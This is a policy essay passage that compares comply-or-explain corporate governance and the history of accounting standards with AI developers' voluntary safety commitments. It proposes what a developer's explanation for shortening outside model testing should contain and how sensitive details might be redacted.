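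The FRC can catch some false claims by reading the rest of the annual report, which lists the directors and their length of service. An outsider cannot work out from an AI developer's product announcement how long testers had with the model. An AI standard should therefore always require the developer to state how it met each recommendation it claims to have followed. A developer that claimed full compliance would have to state that testers had 20 working days with the final model, and the testers would know if this were false.

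### Complying to avoid an explanation

A company may also follow a recommendation that does not suit it because explaining a departure would be harder. It would have to draft the explanation, defend it to investors and risk a vote against a director, whereas it can often comply by making an appointment or changing a contract. The chairman of the publisher Informa complained in a 2005 letter to the *Financial Times* that shareholder organisations either ignored explanations or criticised companies for not ticking every box. PQ magazine's *FRC issues ‘comply and explain’ reminder* reports that the FRC's chief executive was worried in 2026 that many companies had come to see following every provision as the safest course.

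ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, writes in *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* that it often bases its British recommendations on how convincing an explanation is. But Cheffins and Reddy (2022) argue in *Thirty Years and Done* that expectations of disclosure and compliance have grown too strong and that much of the Code is now irrelevant. They would abolish both the Code and comply-or-explain.

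Some reluctance to explain departures from a standard would be useful for AI safety, since it could push a developer to give testers the full 20 days recommended. But it could also lead a developer to follow the standard's wording while defeating its purpose, perhaps by giving testers 20 days but limiting them to a few hundred questions a day. A developer might also drop a better method because the recommended one needs no explanation. The standards body should therefore make good explanations easier to defend than bad ones, for instance by publishing examples of departures it found justified.

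### What high compliance might mean

Defenders of the Code see high compliance as a success. *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’* (Hinks, 2015) reports that Sir Win Bischoff, then chairman of the FRC, cited a survey of FTSE 350 companies by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, in which 94% complied with all the provisions or all but one or two in 2014. Bischoff argued that the flexibility of comply-or-explain had allowed more demanding standards than hard rules could. On this view, companies rarely need to explain because the recommendations are sound and most boards have adopted them.

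The 2005 study gives this view some support. Compliance rose most on provisions that were in the Combined Code but not the Cadbury Code. The share of companies with a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%, and the share whose directors had contracts of a year or less rose from 35% to 80%. But the compliance rate would be the same whether companies made these changes because the practices were good or because they feared criticism.

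If boards were choosing what suited them, some compliant companies should have later departed for good reasons as their circumstances changed. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found only one company that stopped complying and gave a specific reason that was not temporary. Most that stopped gave no explanation. Companies may have felt unable to depart openly, although the researchers also considered that valid long-term exceptions may be rare.

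Voting records would test this more directly. If investors oppose well-explained departures as often as badly explained ones, companies have good reason to comply whatever their circumstances. If investors tolerate the well-explained ones, high compliance is more likely to reflect agreement with the Code. Researchers could also take a random sample of companies that claim full compliance and check how many have achieved what the recommendations were meant to achieve.

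Researchers would need to compare organisations under the rule with organisations outside it to find out whether compliance improves results. *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites such research on greenhouse gases. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. That requirement was a legal one, so a private standard might have a weaker effect. For AI testing, researchers could compare how many dangerous faults outside testers find in 20 days and in five, and how many of these the developer fixes before release.

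The 2005 study also offers a way to decide which recommendations should stay flexible. For each provision, the researchers divided the number of specific explanations by the number of departures with no explanation. A low ratio meant that companies were using the flexibility mainly to avoid the provision. The researchers suggested that lawmakers could make the two provisions on non-executive directors compulsory, since the ratio was low and at least 95% of companies already complied. An AI standards body could calculate the same ratio after a few years and turn some recommendations into requirements, though it would need a way other than legislation to enforce them.

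### What an AI developer should have to state

These failures largely determine the minimum that an AI developer's explanation should contain. It should begin with the number of the provision and the exact departure from it, in figures where possible. For example, the developer should write "five working days instead of 20" rather than "a shortened testing period", which leaves the size of the reduction unclear.

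A developer's reason for not complying should include facts about its own situation that someone could check. This test excludes stock phrases, but a bad reason can still pass it. For example, "A competitor was due to release its model on Tuesday" is specific and verifiable. The standard should therefore also require the developer to explain why it rejected the obvious alternative, which in this case is a later release.

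The developer must then state how the departure affects risk. Companies are likely to avoid this part if they can. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out several leading developers that are not publicly listed, and a company may be managing a risk that it does not mention. Still, the standard should supply the list of severe risks and require the developer to say how the departure affects each one, or that it does not know.

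A substitute measure is what the developer did to make up for the departure. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies state which risks they face and which measures address them. Explanations should likewise link each substitute measure to the risks it addresses. For example, restricting a model to existing customers may reduce the number of people who could misuse it, but does little to prevent the model from misbehaving on its own.

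The explanation also needs an end date. For late testing, this is the day the testers will finish, and for a departure the developer intends to keep, it is the day the developer will reconsider it. Finally, the developer should name the person who approved the departure. The European Commission asks how a company took its decision, and having to give a name makes it harder to answer vaguely. The head of evaluation's signed statement could serve this purpose. The FRC lets companies decide how fully to address its criteria, but an AI standard should make all seven items compulsory, because a developer could otherwise leave out the effect on risk.

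### Three explanations for five days of testing

Suppose the 20-day recommendation is number 7 in the standard and a developer has given its testers five days. A poor explanation might read:

> "We worked closely with leading external experts before release and are satisfied that the testing was appropriate to the model's risk profile."

A reader could not tell from this that the developer had departed from the standard. It contains none of the seven items, and the developer could reuse it for every model it releases.

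A middling explanation might read:

> "We departed from recommendation 7, which asks for 20 working days of outside testing. Testers had five days because we urgently needed to replace an earlier model that had a security fault. We take testing seriously and expect to meet the recommendation in future."

This explanation gives the provision, the size of the departure and a reason that someone could investigate. But a government official would not know which tests the developer had skipped, whether it had done anything to make up for skipping them, or who had decided that five days was enough. The promise is about future models, so the official also would not know whether anyone will finish testing this one.

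A good explanation would be longer:

> "Under Recommendation 7, we should give outside testers 20 working days with the final model. We gave them five, from 2 to 6 March, and released the model on 9 March. We did not wait longer because our previous model had a fault that let malicious web pages take control of it and send users' files to strangers. We could not repair it, and switching it off without a replacement would have disrupted emergency call centres that rely on it. The testers completed 50 of their 120 planned tests. They finished the tests on hacking, ran only a few on misalignment, which showed no signs of it, and did not start those on biological weapons. They had no time to investigate odd results. We therefore do not know whether this model gives more help with biological weapons than the last one, and our evidence on misalignment is weak. Until the tests are complete, only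 existing customers can use the model. We block detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, and we do not let the model act without a person's approval. The testers will have another 15 working days, until 27 March, and will publish their findings by 3 April. Our chief executive, Anna Weber, approved the release. Our head of evaluation, Tom Reid, advised her that five days was too short."

This explanation contains all seven items, and a reader can use them to challenge the decision. They might ask why the call centres could not have switched to a competitor's model for three weeks, or whether the developer could have released the new model to them alone. A standards body that grades explanations should give this one full marks for content even if it thinks the release was a mistake. It could criticise the decision separately.

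### Reasons that are dangerous to publish

The good explanation includes two facts that a cautious developer might want to withhold. The first is what was wrong with the previous model. If some customers are still running it, attackers can use the description to exploit the fault. The second is that nobody outside the company has tested the new model for biological weapons risks, from which a would-be attacker can learn where to look.

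Corporate governance offers little guidance here, because publishing an explanation about directors rarely endangers anyone. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues considered a company that explains a departure privately to its main shareholders and says little in its annual report. They thought that a company with genuine reasons could publish them at no significant extra cost. An AI developer that publishes its genuine reasons may cause serious harm to itself and to the public.

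Only part of an explanation is likely to be dangerous to publish. The number of testing days, the end date and the name of the chief executive would help an attacker very little. Even a sensitive reason can often be described in general terms. GlaxoSmithKline told shareholders in 2002 that it gave executive directors 24 months' notice partly to protect its intellectual property. It described the restrictions in their contracts without revealing any trade secrets, and Faure-Grimaud and colleagues graded the explanation as good.

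With redaction, the developer publishes the explanation and marks the passages it has removed. This takes little work and shows readers that something is missing, but they can't tell whether it is a security fault or merely something embarrassing. The standard could reduce the temptation to redact embarrassing material by requiring a category for each removal, such as "unrepaired security fault", and a review date. This would suit the fault in the old model, which the developer could describe once nobody was using the model. It would work less well for a dangerous capability, which might remain dangerous to describe for as long as the model exists.

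In a confidential filing, the developer gives the full explanation to the standards body or a government office and publishes a shorter one. The recipient can compare filings and might notice that three developers skipped the same test for the same reason. But a private body would have to protect the secrets of several competing companies, and its records of unfixed flaws would attract spies and criminals. Readers could not see the full explanation, so they would also have to trust the body to object to a bad one.

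An auditor could instead read the full explanation on the developer's premises and publish a signed opinion on whether the secret reason was true, whether publishing it would be dangerous, and whether the public version gave a fair impression of the risk. This would avoid collecting developers' secrets in one place. However, the auditor would need enough technical knowledge to challenge the developer, and might be reluctant to do so if the developer paid the fee.

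Redaction checked by an auditor seems the best default. Confidential filing seems better for the few cases where someone needs to compare dangerous details across companies. In the five-day example, the developer could replace its description of the fault with "a serious security fault, which we will describe when all customers have stopped using the old model". The auditor would confirm that the fault existed and that the developer could not repair it.

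The missing biological tests are harder to disclose safely. The developer could write that testers had not finished checking "one category of severe risk" and let the auditor confirm which one. This would help an attacker less, but a hospital or university would not know that it should restrict its own users' access. The developer should therefore tell such customers and the relevant government office directly which category it is, and name it publicly once the tests are complete. It should still publish the number of unfinished tests on the day of release, so that nobody assumes testing lasted 20 days when it lasted five.

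## How private accounting standards came to bind companies

A comply-or-explain rule can fail because nobody makes companies explain, even if it specifies exactly what an explanation must contain. For decades, professional accounting bodies in the United States and Britain had this problem with their private standards for company accounts, which companies and auditors sometimes ignored until the law gave the standards some backing. The American regulator eventually presumed that departures were misleading even when companies disclosed them. Britain still let companies depart from a standard but legally required them to give their reasons.

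### The SEC's 1938 policy

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has regulated American securities markets since 1934, had the legal power to write accounting rules itself. Its chief accountant, Carman Blough, argued that it lacked the time and resources to do so, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Substantial Authoritative Support*. In its early years, the SEC also let some companies disclose questionable accounting instead of correcting it.

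The SEC tightened its policy on companies' accounting methods on 25 April 1938. Its statement, included in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), distinguished methods that had "substantial authoritative support" from those that did not. If a method had no such support and the amounts were material, the SEC presumed that the accounts were misleading, whatever the footnotes disclosed. If the method had support but the SEC preferred another, the company could keep its method and disclose it, unless the SEC had already published its own view.

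Blough had published such views since 1937 and continued to do so under the new policy. In May 1938 he wrote that a company should not count dividends on its own shares as income when it held those shares in a special fund, because it had already counted the earnings used to pay the dividends. A company that still counted them as income could no longer rely on disclosure. In the same month he sent accountants a list of common faults in the accounts they certified. These included failing to explain the effect of departing from generally accepted principles and hedging an opinion with phrases such as "subject to the foregoing".

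The SEC had not said which principles had authoritative support. The American Institute of Accountants, a professional body, responded by expanding its Committee on Accounting Procedure and assigning it to issue pronouncements, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Partnership is Encouraged*. The committee's bulletins did not quickly produce a settled body of rules. In a 1948 speech, *Generally Accepted Accounting Principles*, the speaker noted that auditors used that phrase constantly and asked where anyone could find a comprehensive statement of the principles.

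### The investment tax credit, 1962 to 1964

In 1959 the institute replaced the committee with an Accounting Principles Board. *The SEC preempts the Accounting Principles Board in 1965* (Zeff, 2007) explains that each of the eight largest accounting firms (the Big Eight) had a seat on it. The institute at first wanted the seats filled by the firms' managing partners, who were used to making executive decisions. Some of them were not technical specialists and did not always read their papers before meetings.

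The Board faced its first serious test when the Revenue Act of 1962 gave companies a tax credit worth a percentage of the cost of new equipment. The Kennedy administration had sponsored the act to encourage investment. The Board had to decide when the credit should appear in a company's profits.

Suppose a company bought a machine for $100,000 that would last ten years and received a 7% credit, which cut its tax bill by $7,000. Under the flow-through method, it added the $7,000 to that year's profit. Under the deferral method, it recorded the machine as costing $93,000 and charged $9,300 a year in depreciation instead of $10,000, which raised profit before tax by $700 a year for ten years. Managers who wanted to report higher profits immediately therefore had a reason to prefer flow-through.

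The Board chose deferral, saying in its 1962 draft that companies should include the credit in income over the productive life of the equipment (*Exposure Drafts, Comment Letters, and Statements of Position*, 1962). It issued the final version as Opinion No. 2 in December, in time for that year's accounts. According to the SEC Historical Society, the representatives of four of the Big Eight dissented, and three of them announced that their firms would not follow the Opinion. Government and industry also complained that companies would have less incentive to invest if the credit did not raise their profits at once.

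In January 1963 the SEC responded to what its *Accounting Series Release No. 096* (1963) called "extensive public discussion". It acknowledged the Board's conclusion but announced that it would also accept another method. Zeff attributes this to lobbying. A company could now disregard the Board's Opinion and still file accounts the SEC would accept.

The SEC did not at first accept everything that companies wanted. Barr (1963), a paper by the SEC's chief accountant that June, describes the SEC and the Board as agreeing that companies should not take 100% of the credit at once. The reason seems to be that only part of the credit was a lasting gain. Under the 1962 Act, a company had to subtract the credit from the cost that it could later deduct from its taxable income. The company with the $7,000 credit would therefore lose $7,000 of deductions, which at the 52% tax rate of the time would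 cost it $3,640 and leave a lasting gain of $3,360.

Congress removed this subtraction in the Revenue Act of 1964, so the whole $7,000 became a lasting gain, which weakened the objection to flow-through. In March 1964 the Board gave way and declared flow-through acceptable in Opinion No. 4. It acknowledged that its Opinions had no authority unless accountants generally accepted them. Leonard Spacek, the managing partner of Arthur Andersen and a member of the Board, dissented. He complained that neither the Board nor the SEC had expressed any concern for investors, and that the Board had approved the kind of accounting that had led to the crash of 1929.

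The Board tried to require deferral again in 1967 and 1971. That year Congress provided that no company had to use any particular method for the credit in accounts that a federal agency regulated. The Board had lost first to the firms that audited under its rules, then to the regulator that could have backed it, and finally to Congress. It could have avoided only the first defeat, by finding out how many firms would comply before it issued the Opinion. It seems to have learned from this, since the SEC Historical Society records that it never again issued an Opinion that important members had vowed not to follow.

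### From disclosure to near-compulsory compliance

In October 1964 the governing council of the accountants' institute adopted a comply-or-explain rule. It required companies' accounts to disclose any departure from the principles in the Board's Opinions or the older committee's bulletins, either in the footnotes or in the auditor's report. The rule took effect for financial years beginning after 31 December 1965. American accountants had used much the same mechanism, without the name, for more than a quarter of a century before the Cadbury Report of 1992, in which Ira Millstein believed comply-or-explain first appeared.

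The new rule covered departures from standards, so it had no effect where no standard existed. By the end of 1964 the Board had issued five Opinions, none of which had narrowed the range of accepted practice. Retailers that sold goods on instalments illustrate the difficulty. They reported the profit when they made the sale but paid tax on it as customers paid them, so they had to show the postponed tax on the balance sheet. The more of this tax they classed as a current liability, the weaker their short-term finances looked.

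Montgomery Ward, which Arthur Andersen audited, had to show $3.9 million of postponed tax as a current liability for the year to February 1965. Its larger rival Sears classed its $454 million of postponed tax, equal to a third of its current liabilities, as non-current. Montgomery Ward's president asked why his company should be at a disadvantage. Spacek promised him that Montgomery Ward could use the lenient treatment too if the Board did not require every retailer to use the stricter one by the end of 1965.

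The Board voted unanimously for Spacek's proposal in June 1965 and then changed its mind. Arthur Andersen petitioned the SEC, which imposed the stricter treatment itself late that year. Manuel Cohen, the SEC's chairman, later said that companies had been using four different methods, each of which auditors had certified as following generally accepted principles. According to Zeff, this was the first time the SEC had issued such a rule after the profession had taken up a question and declined to settle it.

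In 1973 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), an independent body, replaced the Accounting Principles Board. The institute's members also wrote the 1964 decision into their code of conduct as Rule 203. Under this rule, an auditor could not certify that accounts followed accepted principles if they departed materially from a standard. The only exception was for unusual circumstances in which compliance would have made the accounts misleading. The auditor then had to describe the departure, the reasons for it and, where practicable, its approximate effects.

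That December the SEC announced that it would treat the FASB's standards as having substantial authoritative support and contrary practices as having none. Under the 1938 policy, the SEC presumed that accounts without such support were misleading, even if the company disclosed what it had done. The private standards therefore became nearly mandatory, because a company that departed from one could no longer expect to satisfy the SEC by explaining why.

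Congress gave the arrangement a clearer legal basis in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a United States government report that considers accounting as a model for AI oversight, explains that the SEC may recognise a private body's principles as "generally accepted" if the body meets certain criteria, such as keeping its standards up to date. The SEC recognised the FASB on this basis in 2003. It also oversees the FASB's budget and can still set accounting standards itself.

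### British standards and inflation accounting

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales issued recommendations on accounting from 1942 to 1969, which are collected in Zeff's *Principles before standards* (2014). Around 1970 the British profession began to issue standards instead. D. R. Myddelton's *Unshackling Accountants* (2016) attributes this change to accountants' fear of government interference. The book criticises accounting standards and was written for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. Day's *A Critical Review of Accounting Standards and The Role Of Government* (2000) also cites earlier research that found fear of government interference to be part of the rationale for private regulation.

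The profession required companies to disclose and explain any material departure from an accounting standard. According to an MP who advised the English institute, they also had to state the financial effects unless this was impracticable, and to explain any omission. This rule was fuller than the one Parliament later adopted, but no law required companies to follow it.

Inflation strained the system. The pound lost three-quarters of its purchasing power between 1965 and 1980, so accounts that compared this year's sales with costs from several years earlier greatly overstated profits. In January 1973 the profession proposed constant purchasing power accounting, which adjusts old costs for the general rise in prices. The government disliked the proposal and appointed a committee of twelve, three of them accountants, led by Francis Sandilands. In September 1975 the committee recommended current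 cost accounting, which replaces old costs with the current cost of the particular goods or equipment.

The methods could produce very different profit figures. Suppose a shop bought a table for £100, prices in general rose by 50%, and the shop sold the table for £140 when a new one cost £120. Ordinary accounts would show a profit of £40, current cost accounts a profit of £20, and constant purchasing power accounts a loss of £10.

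The government gave the accounting bodies just over two months to respond and then told them to write a standard based on current costs. The guidance manual for the first draft ran to more than 400 pages. In 1977 the members of the English institute passed a resolution that current cost accounting should not be compulsory. The standard-setters abandoned the first draft as too complex and issued temporary guidelines. The final standard, SSAP 16, came out in March 1980 and applied to listed and other large companies.

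Companies seemed to accept the current cost standard at first. When the Bank of England surveyed companies in 1980, all of them said they would comply once they had to. In a 1982 parliamentary answer, recorded in Hansard's *Current cost accounting*, a minister said about 85% of companies included current cost statements. But according to the IEA book, many companies soon ignored the standard, with the connivance of their auditors. By February 1985 the standard-setters were considering a replacement.

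Myddelton blames government interference and flaws in the standard, such as measuring depreciation in end-of-year pounds and other expenses in average pounds for the year. He had argued for a rival method, constant purchasing power accounting, since 1965, so he was not a neutral critic. Inflation had also fallen sharply since 1980, which made the extra figures less useful. Companies were paying to prepare a second set of figures but could not use the current cost adjustments to reduce their tax, as a minister confirmed in Hansard's *Corporation tax*.

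The government openly supported SSAP 16, but no law required companies to follow it or to explain why they had not. Their auditors could have objected, but many of them belonged to the institute that had voted against making the method compulsory.

### The Dearing Report and the Companies Act 1989

In 1988 a committee under Sir Ron Dearing reported on how Britain should make and enforce accounting standards. It recommended that directors state in their accounts whether they had followed the standards and give reasons for any departure. The government told the House of Lords that 33 of the 40 responses to its consultation supported the idea outright and three gave it qualified support (Hansard, 1989).

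The *Companies Act 1989* put this into law. It required public companies and large private ones to state whether they had prepared their accounts in accordance with applicable standards and to give "particulars of any material departure from those standards and the reasons for it". It did not make the standards compulsory. Lord Peston, speaking in the Lords as a layman, could not see why Parliament did not require everyone to comply. The minister said the House would be weary of hearing the arguments again and offered to write to him.

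John Redwood, the minister responsible in the House of Commons, had given the reasons two weeks earlier. He said that the strength of accounting standards was that they were more flexible than statute could be (Hansard, 1989). If they acquired legal force, he said, accountants would start to write and interpret them like statutes, attending to the letter instead of the spirit. The Cadbury Committee later gave much the same reason for preferring a code.

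The Commons also debated whether a company should have to state the financial effect of departing from a standard. An earlier version of the bill required this, but Redwood removed the requirement. Jeremy Hanley, the MP who advised the English institute, objected that readers would lose the information needed to work out what the accounts would have looked like under the standard. He also warned that removing a requirement the profession already had might make compliance harder to enforce. Redwood said at the end of the debate that a company would have no reason to depart from a standard if it had to calculate the exact consequence.

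Hanley had the better argument. A company with a good reason for its method could publish both figures and let readers choose. Redwood's objection would be stronger for an AI developer, because nobody can calculate the effect of skipping a safety test as precisely as the effect of changing a depreciation rate. But the developer could still admit that it does not know the effect.

The government also backed a new private body, the Financial Reporting Council, with Dearing as its first chairman. According to Hansard (1990), the accountancy bodies, the Stock Exchange and the Bank of England promised initial funding, and the government agreed to pay about a third of the costs. The budget included a substantial sum for legal disputes over defective accounts. According to Hansard (1991), the council's subsidiary, the Financial Reporting Review Panel, could take companies to court from 1 February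 1991. It could ask the court to declare that a company's accounts did not comply with the Companies Act.

Companies kept the option to explain when the panel received this power. A company that disclosed a departure from a standard and gave its reasons met the new disclosure requirement. It could still be taken to court if the departure meant that its accounts no longer gave the "true and fair view" of its finances that the law separately required. Three months after the panel received its power, the council helped to set up the Cadbury Committee, which took the same comply-or-explain approach to company boards.

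### What gave the standards their force

Both countries had compulsory audits before the law backed any accounting standards. American companies that registered securities with the SEC had to file accounts certified by an independent accountant, and British law had required companies to have an auditor since the beginning of the twentieth century. An auditor can tell readers about a departure that the company would rather hide. But audits achieved little when auditors accepted several methods, as with the instalment retailers, or saw no need for the standard, as with SSAP 16. The legal changes gave auditors a definite text to check the accounts against. After 2002, American auditors of listed companies also had to follow auditing standards from a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

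Auditors are more likely to object if someone can discipline them for keeping quiet. In the United States the SEC had this power long before it endorsed the FASB. It could bar accountants from practising before it, and its *Accounting Series Releases* list many such proceedings, some against large firms. It permanently barred one accountant, C. Cecil Bryant. The SEC also policed auditors' independence. In 1937 it refused to treat a firm as independent because one partner's shares in a client were worth more than 1% of his personal fortune.

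Three of the Big Eight accounting firms were able to reject Opinion No. 2 because the SEC did not require them to follow it. After 1973, an auditor who wrongly certified a departure from the standards broke Rule 203 and could face discipline from the profession, much as an actuary can for an undisclosed deviation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has since added inspections, investigations and sanctions under the SEC's supervision, according to NTIA. In Britain, auditors still largely regulated themselves in 1989. John Garrett, speaking for the opposition, called the profession secretive and wanted the new council to supervise it, but the council had no authority over auditors.

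A regulator that can refuse a company's accounts does not have to rely on the auditor. The SEC had this power from the start and explained in 1938 how it would use it. But it did not commit to a particular body's standards, so in 1963 it could approve a method the Board had rejected. That changed in 1973, when the SEC declared in advance whose standards it would enforce. Britain had no specialist body with a comparable power until the Review Panel in 1991, and the Panel still had to persuade a judge.

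Readers of company accounts needed comparable figures long before any of these laws. A lender could not sensibly compare Sears with Montgomery Ward while the two classified deferred tax differently. In *One Year Later*, an essay on what AI regulation could learn from accounting, O'Reilly (2025) notes that once American law required standard reports for investors, banks began to ask for the same reports before lending. This gave companies a commercial reason to follow the standards even where the law did not require it.

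However, powerful readers of company accounts do not always press for better public standards. Day interviewed British government departments in 1990 and found that many used company accounts. Most could obtain whatever else they needed through contracts, grant conditions or legal powers, and only the Office of Fair Trading said it needed more information than it could get. The readers who depended most on the published figures had the least power to demand better ones.

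The American history suggests that the SEC's advance endorsement of private standards mattered most. By 1938 the United States had compulsory audits, discipline for auditors, a regulator that could refuse accounts, and investors who wanted to compare companies, but private standards did not reliably bind companies until 1973. Rule 203 and the FASB's independence also date from that year, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the SEC's endorsement.

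### Whether consensus did the work

A rival explanation is that accountants came to agree on good practice and the law only ratified it. O'Reilly gives roughly this account, writing that after the 1929 crash the American institute standardised methods that businesses had developed over centuries, and that government action then put the idea into law. On this view, an AI standards body should concentrate on finding practices that most developers already accept, and can seek legal backing later.

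The order of events does not fit this account well. The securities laws were already in force when the institute expanded its committee in 1938 in response to the SEC's policy. Detzen's *A “New Deal” for the profession* likewise attributes the committee's new role to New Deal regulation. The SEC Historical Society describes accepted principles in the 1930s as "embryonic, at best". In Britain the fear of legislation came before the standards. In both countries the government influenced the profession's private rules long before it formally recognised them.

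Accountants also complied with standards they disagreed with. FASB (1985) reported that debate over most of its standards ended soon after it issued them, and that those who disagreed still had to comply. It added that, after a while, many critics might prefer keeping a standard they had opposed to reopening the question. The FASB was describing its own success, but its account is plausible, because companies that have already paid to change their systems have little reason to want another change. Some of the agreement an observer would have found in 1985 therefore probably resulted from compliance rather than causing it.

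Britain's Accounting Standards Board, which took over standard-setting in 1990, was also willing to proceed without agreement. In 1995 it published a draft statement of the principles behind its standards. Myddelton compared the responses of six leading accounting firms on eight basic points. Most of the firms disagreed with the Board on every point, and Price Waterhouse concluded that the Board "must start again". The Board published a revised draft in 1999 with few changes, although it retreated for a time from its preference for current values. Unlike the standards, the statement was not something companies had to follow, so this episode is better evidence of the Board's independence than of companies' compliance.

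Standards still depended on support from companies and auditors. Opinion No. 2 failed because half of the Big Eight opposed it, and the SEC would have found it hard to reject the accounts of all their clients. SSAP 16 had the support of successive governments but collapsed once companies and auditors lost patience with it. Statutory backing might have kept it in force for longer, but legislators can also side with companies, as Congress did when it intervened in 1971.

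Legal backing seems to have made standards harder for large accounting firms to defeat. In 1963 a few large firms could defeat a standard by announcing that they would not follow it. After 1973 a large firm could argue against a standard while the FASB was drafting it, but then had to apply it or risk the SEC rejecting its clients' accounts. An AI standards body without such backing would be in the Accounting Principles Board's position, and two or three of the largest developers could probably defeat any recommendation they disliked.

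## How AI developers have treated their voluntary safety commitments

AI developers have accepted two sets of voluntary safety commitments, one from the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Leading developers have rarely refused as openly as the three large accounting firms that announced in the 1960s that they would not follow a private standard. Whether the developers kept their promises is much harder to find out, partly because each company decided for itself what it had promised.

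### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight commitments. The companies promised to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. They also promised to report their models' capabilities and limits, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

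The July signatories limited their White House commitments to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. On a literal reading, a company that never built anything stronger than GPT-4 had promised nothing. The September signatories' commitments covered models more powerful than their own best model at the time. The White House set up no system for checking compliance, and only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything.

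### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, including Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France and Samsung from South Korea. They agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025 (archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and explain how it chose them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

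The Seoul text also contains something close to a comply-or-explain rule. It says that companies' approaches may change, and that when they do, "organisations will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Companies must also report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. However, companies have to give reasons only when they change their approach, not when they fail to follow it, and the text doesn't name anyone to judge those reasons.

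Four more companies have since signed, bringing the total to 20. Twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Williams and Freund still counted twelve in March 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, and Magic and NVIDIA signed later.

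*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are neither on that list nor on the list of signatories with a framework. Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check, and eight of the 20 signatories had apparently not kept it. The Seoul text sets no consequence for breaking the promise. Laws in the European Union and California now require some developers to have a framework, so later adoptions will be weaker evidence of what companies do voluntarily.

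Some of the published frameworks also omit things that the signatories had promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, but none in those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. These three may not have breached the commitments, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. The absence of any conditions for stopping is harder to excuse. METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks and for halting deployment in nine, and Cohere's had neither. METR was comparing the frameworks with one another, but readers can also compare its results with the Seoul text, because all the signatories had agreed to it.

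### Scoring companies on what they published

To measure progress on the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, such as employees who might steal a model's weights. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the others in discussion with their co-authors.

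The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry consortium, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The Forum does not deserve credit for the whole gap. Its members include the developers of the best-known models, which already had more to publish and more people asking for it. Membership also counted directly toward at least one indicator, which measured whether a company belonged to a group that shares information about risks. All six members had signed in July 2023, but so had Inflection, which scored only 37%. This suggests that signing early was not enough to produce a high score.

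The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, got two of three possible points. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only 17% is consistent with its other numbers, because five companies with at most two points each would put the average below 21%. The companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34% and eight scores of zero.

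A zero means the researchers found no adequate published evidence, so the company may still have done what it promised. Secrecy about weight security is partly reasonable, because a detailed description could help a thief. But at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators, so the others could safely have disclosed something. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low scores on rewards, because a reward can only encourage outsiders to report flaws if they know about it.

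High scores can also overstate what companies did. Companies averaged 92% on identifying AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of them received full marks without making models that produce either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step because the White House had not defined what would be enough.

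Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had met them. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done. A comply-or-explain rule would also require companies to justify anything they had not done.

### Scoring the written policies

Stelling and colleagues assessed the quality of the twelve safety frameworks as written policies, whereas the White House study measured whether companies had published evidence of taking certain steps. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which covered identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and deciding who is responsible. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". For each group of criteria, one researcher scored the frameworks first, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent.

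The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. None reached 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk the company would accept. All twelve scored zero on letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without interference, a gap that an AI standard relying on such evaluators would need to address first.

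The criteria came from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers call them aspirational. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, and they publish the quotation and reasoning behind each score so that readers can disagree.

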